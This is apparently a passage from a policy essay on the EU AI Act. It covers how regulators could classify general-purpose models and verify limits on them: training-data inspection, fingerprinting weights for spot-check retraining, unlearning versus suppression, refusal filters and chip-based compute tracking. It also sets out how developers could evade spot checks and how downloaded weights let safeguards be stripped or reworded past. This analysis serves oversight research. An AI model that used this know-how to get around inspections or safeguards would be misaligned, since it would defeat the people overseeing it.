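The experiments on modality support the emphasis on language. Adding pictures to a text model's training hardly changed its general language scores, and the video model Wan 2.5 failed at school arithmetic without a language model's help. In separate answers about the Act, the European Commission says that a model can be significantly general within a single modality if that modality is flexible enough. A developer therefore couldn't make a text model count as narrow under the Act by leaving out images.

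A test based on output can miss what a model learned from its training data. The robot model RT-2 outputs movements, but it started from a model trained on text and pictures from the web. A test of its movements alone would put it in the same group as the chess program. Under the guidelines, a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, but again somebody would have to test for that.

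Generality is also a poor indicator of some dangers. By the formula above, training the DNA model Evo 2 took about $2\times10^{24}$ operations, twenty times the threshold, but the model doesn't meet the criterion because it writes DNA rather than language. That is sensible for a test of generality, but the model's developers were worried enough to leave a whole group of viruses out of its training data.

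Talkie, by contrast, can write about most things that people knew in 1930, but its training took only about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The largest models in Wu and colleagues' comparison of pictures with blank padding took about $6\times10^{21}$ operations to train. Most of the evidence on modality therefore comes from models below the threshold, so it can't show whether the Commission set the threshold at the right level.

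A cap on output would make no difference to this test, because the guidelines classify the model and not the software around it.

### What an inspector could check

A developer who limits a model's training data can show the data to an inspector. Searching it for a forbidden subject would cost far less than training the model did. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most providers of general-purpose models must already document their training process, data and computing, and give these records to the AI Office on request. Some open-source providers are exempt from that duty, but every provider must publish a summary of the training content.

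It is harder to confirm that these data produced the model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save fingerprints of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could start from the weights at one of these points, repeat the training on the declared data up to the next point, and check whether the results matched.

Such spot checks would easily miss a small amount of cheating. Suppose that a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer secretly used forbidden material in five of them. An inspector who repeats 100 intervals chosen at random, at 1% of the original cost, finds at least one of the five with a probability of about

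$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

If 500 intervals contain forbidden material, the probability of detection rises to more than 99%. Five intervals are 0.05% of the run, about the same share as the 300 million tokens of further training that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. A developer who used three times as much forbidden material would still escape detection about 86% of the time.

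The inspector could also test the finished model. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing an ability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights. The paper lists certifying that an ability is absent as an open problem, because a model can fail a test and then recover the ability after fine-tuning. A model may also rebuild forbidden knowledge from harmless facts it still has. The most informative check may be to retrain a copy on the missing subject and measure how much material it needs to relearn it, though needing a lot would show only that this one attempt was difficult.

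Even after a limit passes inspection, someone can undo it by retraining the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, as the *Deep Ignorance* models were, that would be over 180 billion tokens, or about 600 times the amount of retraining they withstood. The Commission designed this rule to spare small developers, and a law that relied on domain limits would need a far lower threshold.

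Companies more often restrict subjects after pretraining, by training a model to refuse certain questions or by using a second model to block them. This is cheaper than retraining, and the operator can lift the restriction for a trusted user. But the ability stays in the weights, and anyone who can download them can remove the protections. An inspector can measure how often the protections fail on thousands of test questions, but can't rule out that a different wording would get through. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that protections are worth having even if they only make misuse harder, since most attackers have limited resources.

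Stating what a product is for is a weaker limit still, because a provider can write an exclusion into the instructions without changing the model. Under draft European guidance from May 2026, as summarized by Mayer Brown, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider describes. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the guidance treats those uses as part of the system's purpose.

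An inspector can more easily verify what a system can access. If ordinary software must approve each payment before a model can make it, the inspector can read that software to see which payments it allows. Siddiqui and colleagues say that such controls can sometimes give firm guarantees if someone has correctly labeled which information the system may trust.

A cap on output is similarly easy to check at one site. An inspector can trace the cables, read the program that releases the answers, and count the bits. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a copy running elsewhere would have no cap, so the inspector would also have to track the chips that could run it. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips, and the chips could enforce limits on computing. Such chips could report how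 much arithmetic they had done, but an inspector couldn't tell from that whether they had trained a model on chemistry or on poetry.
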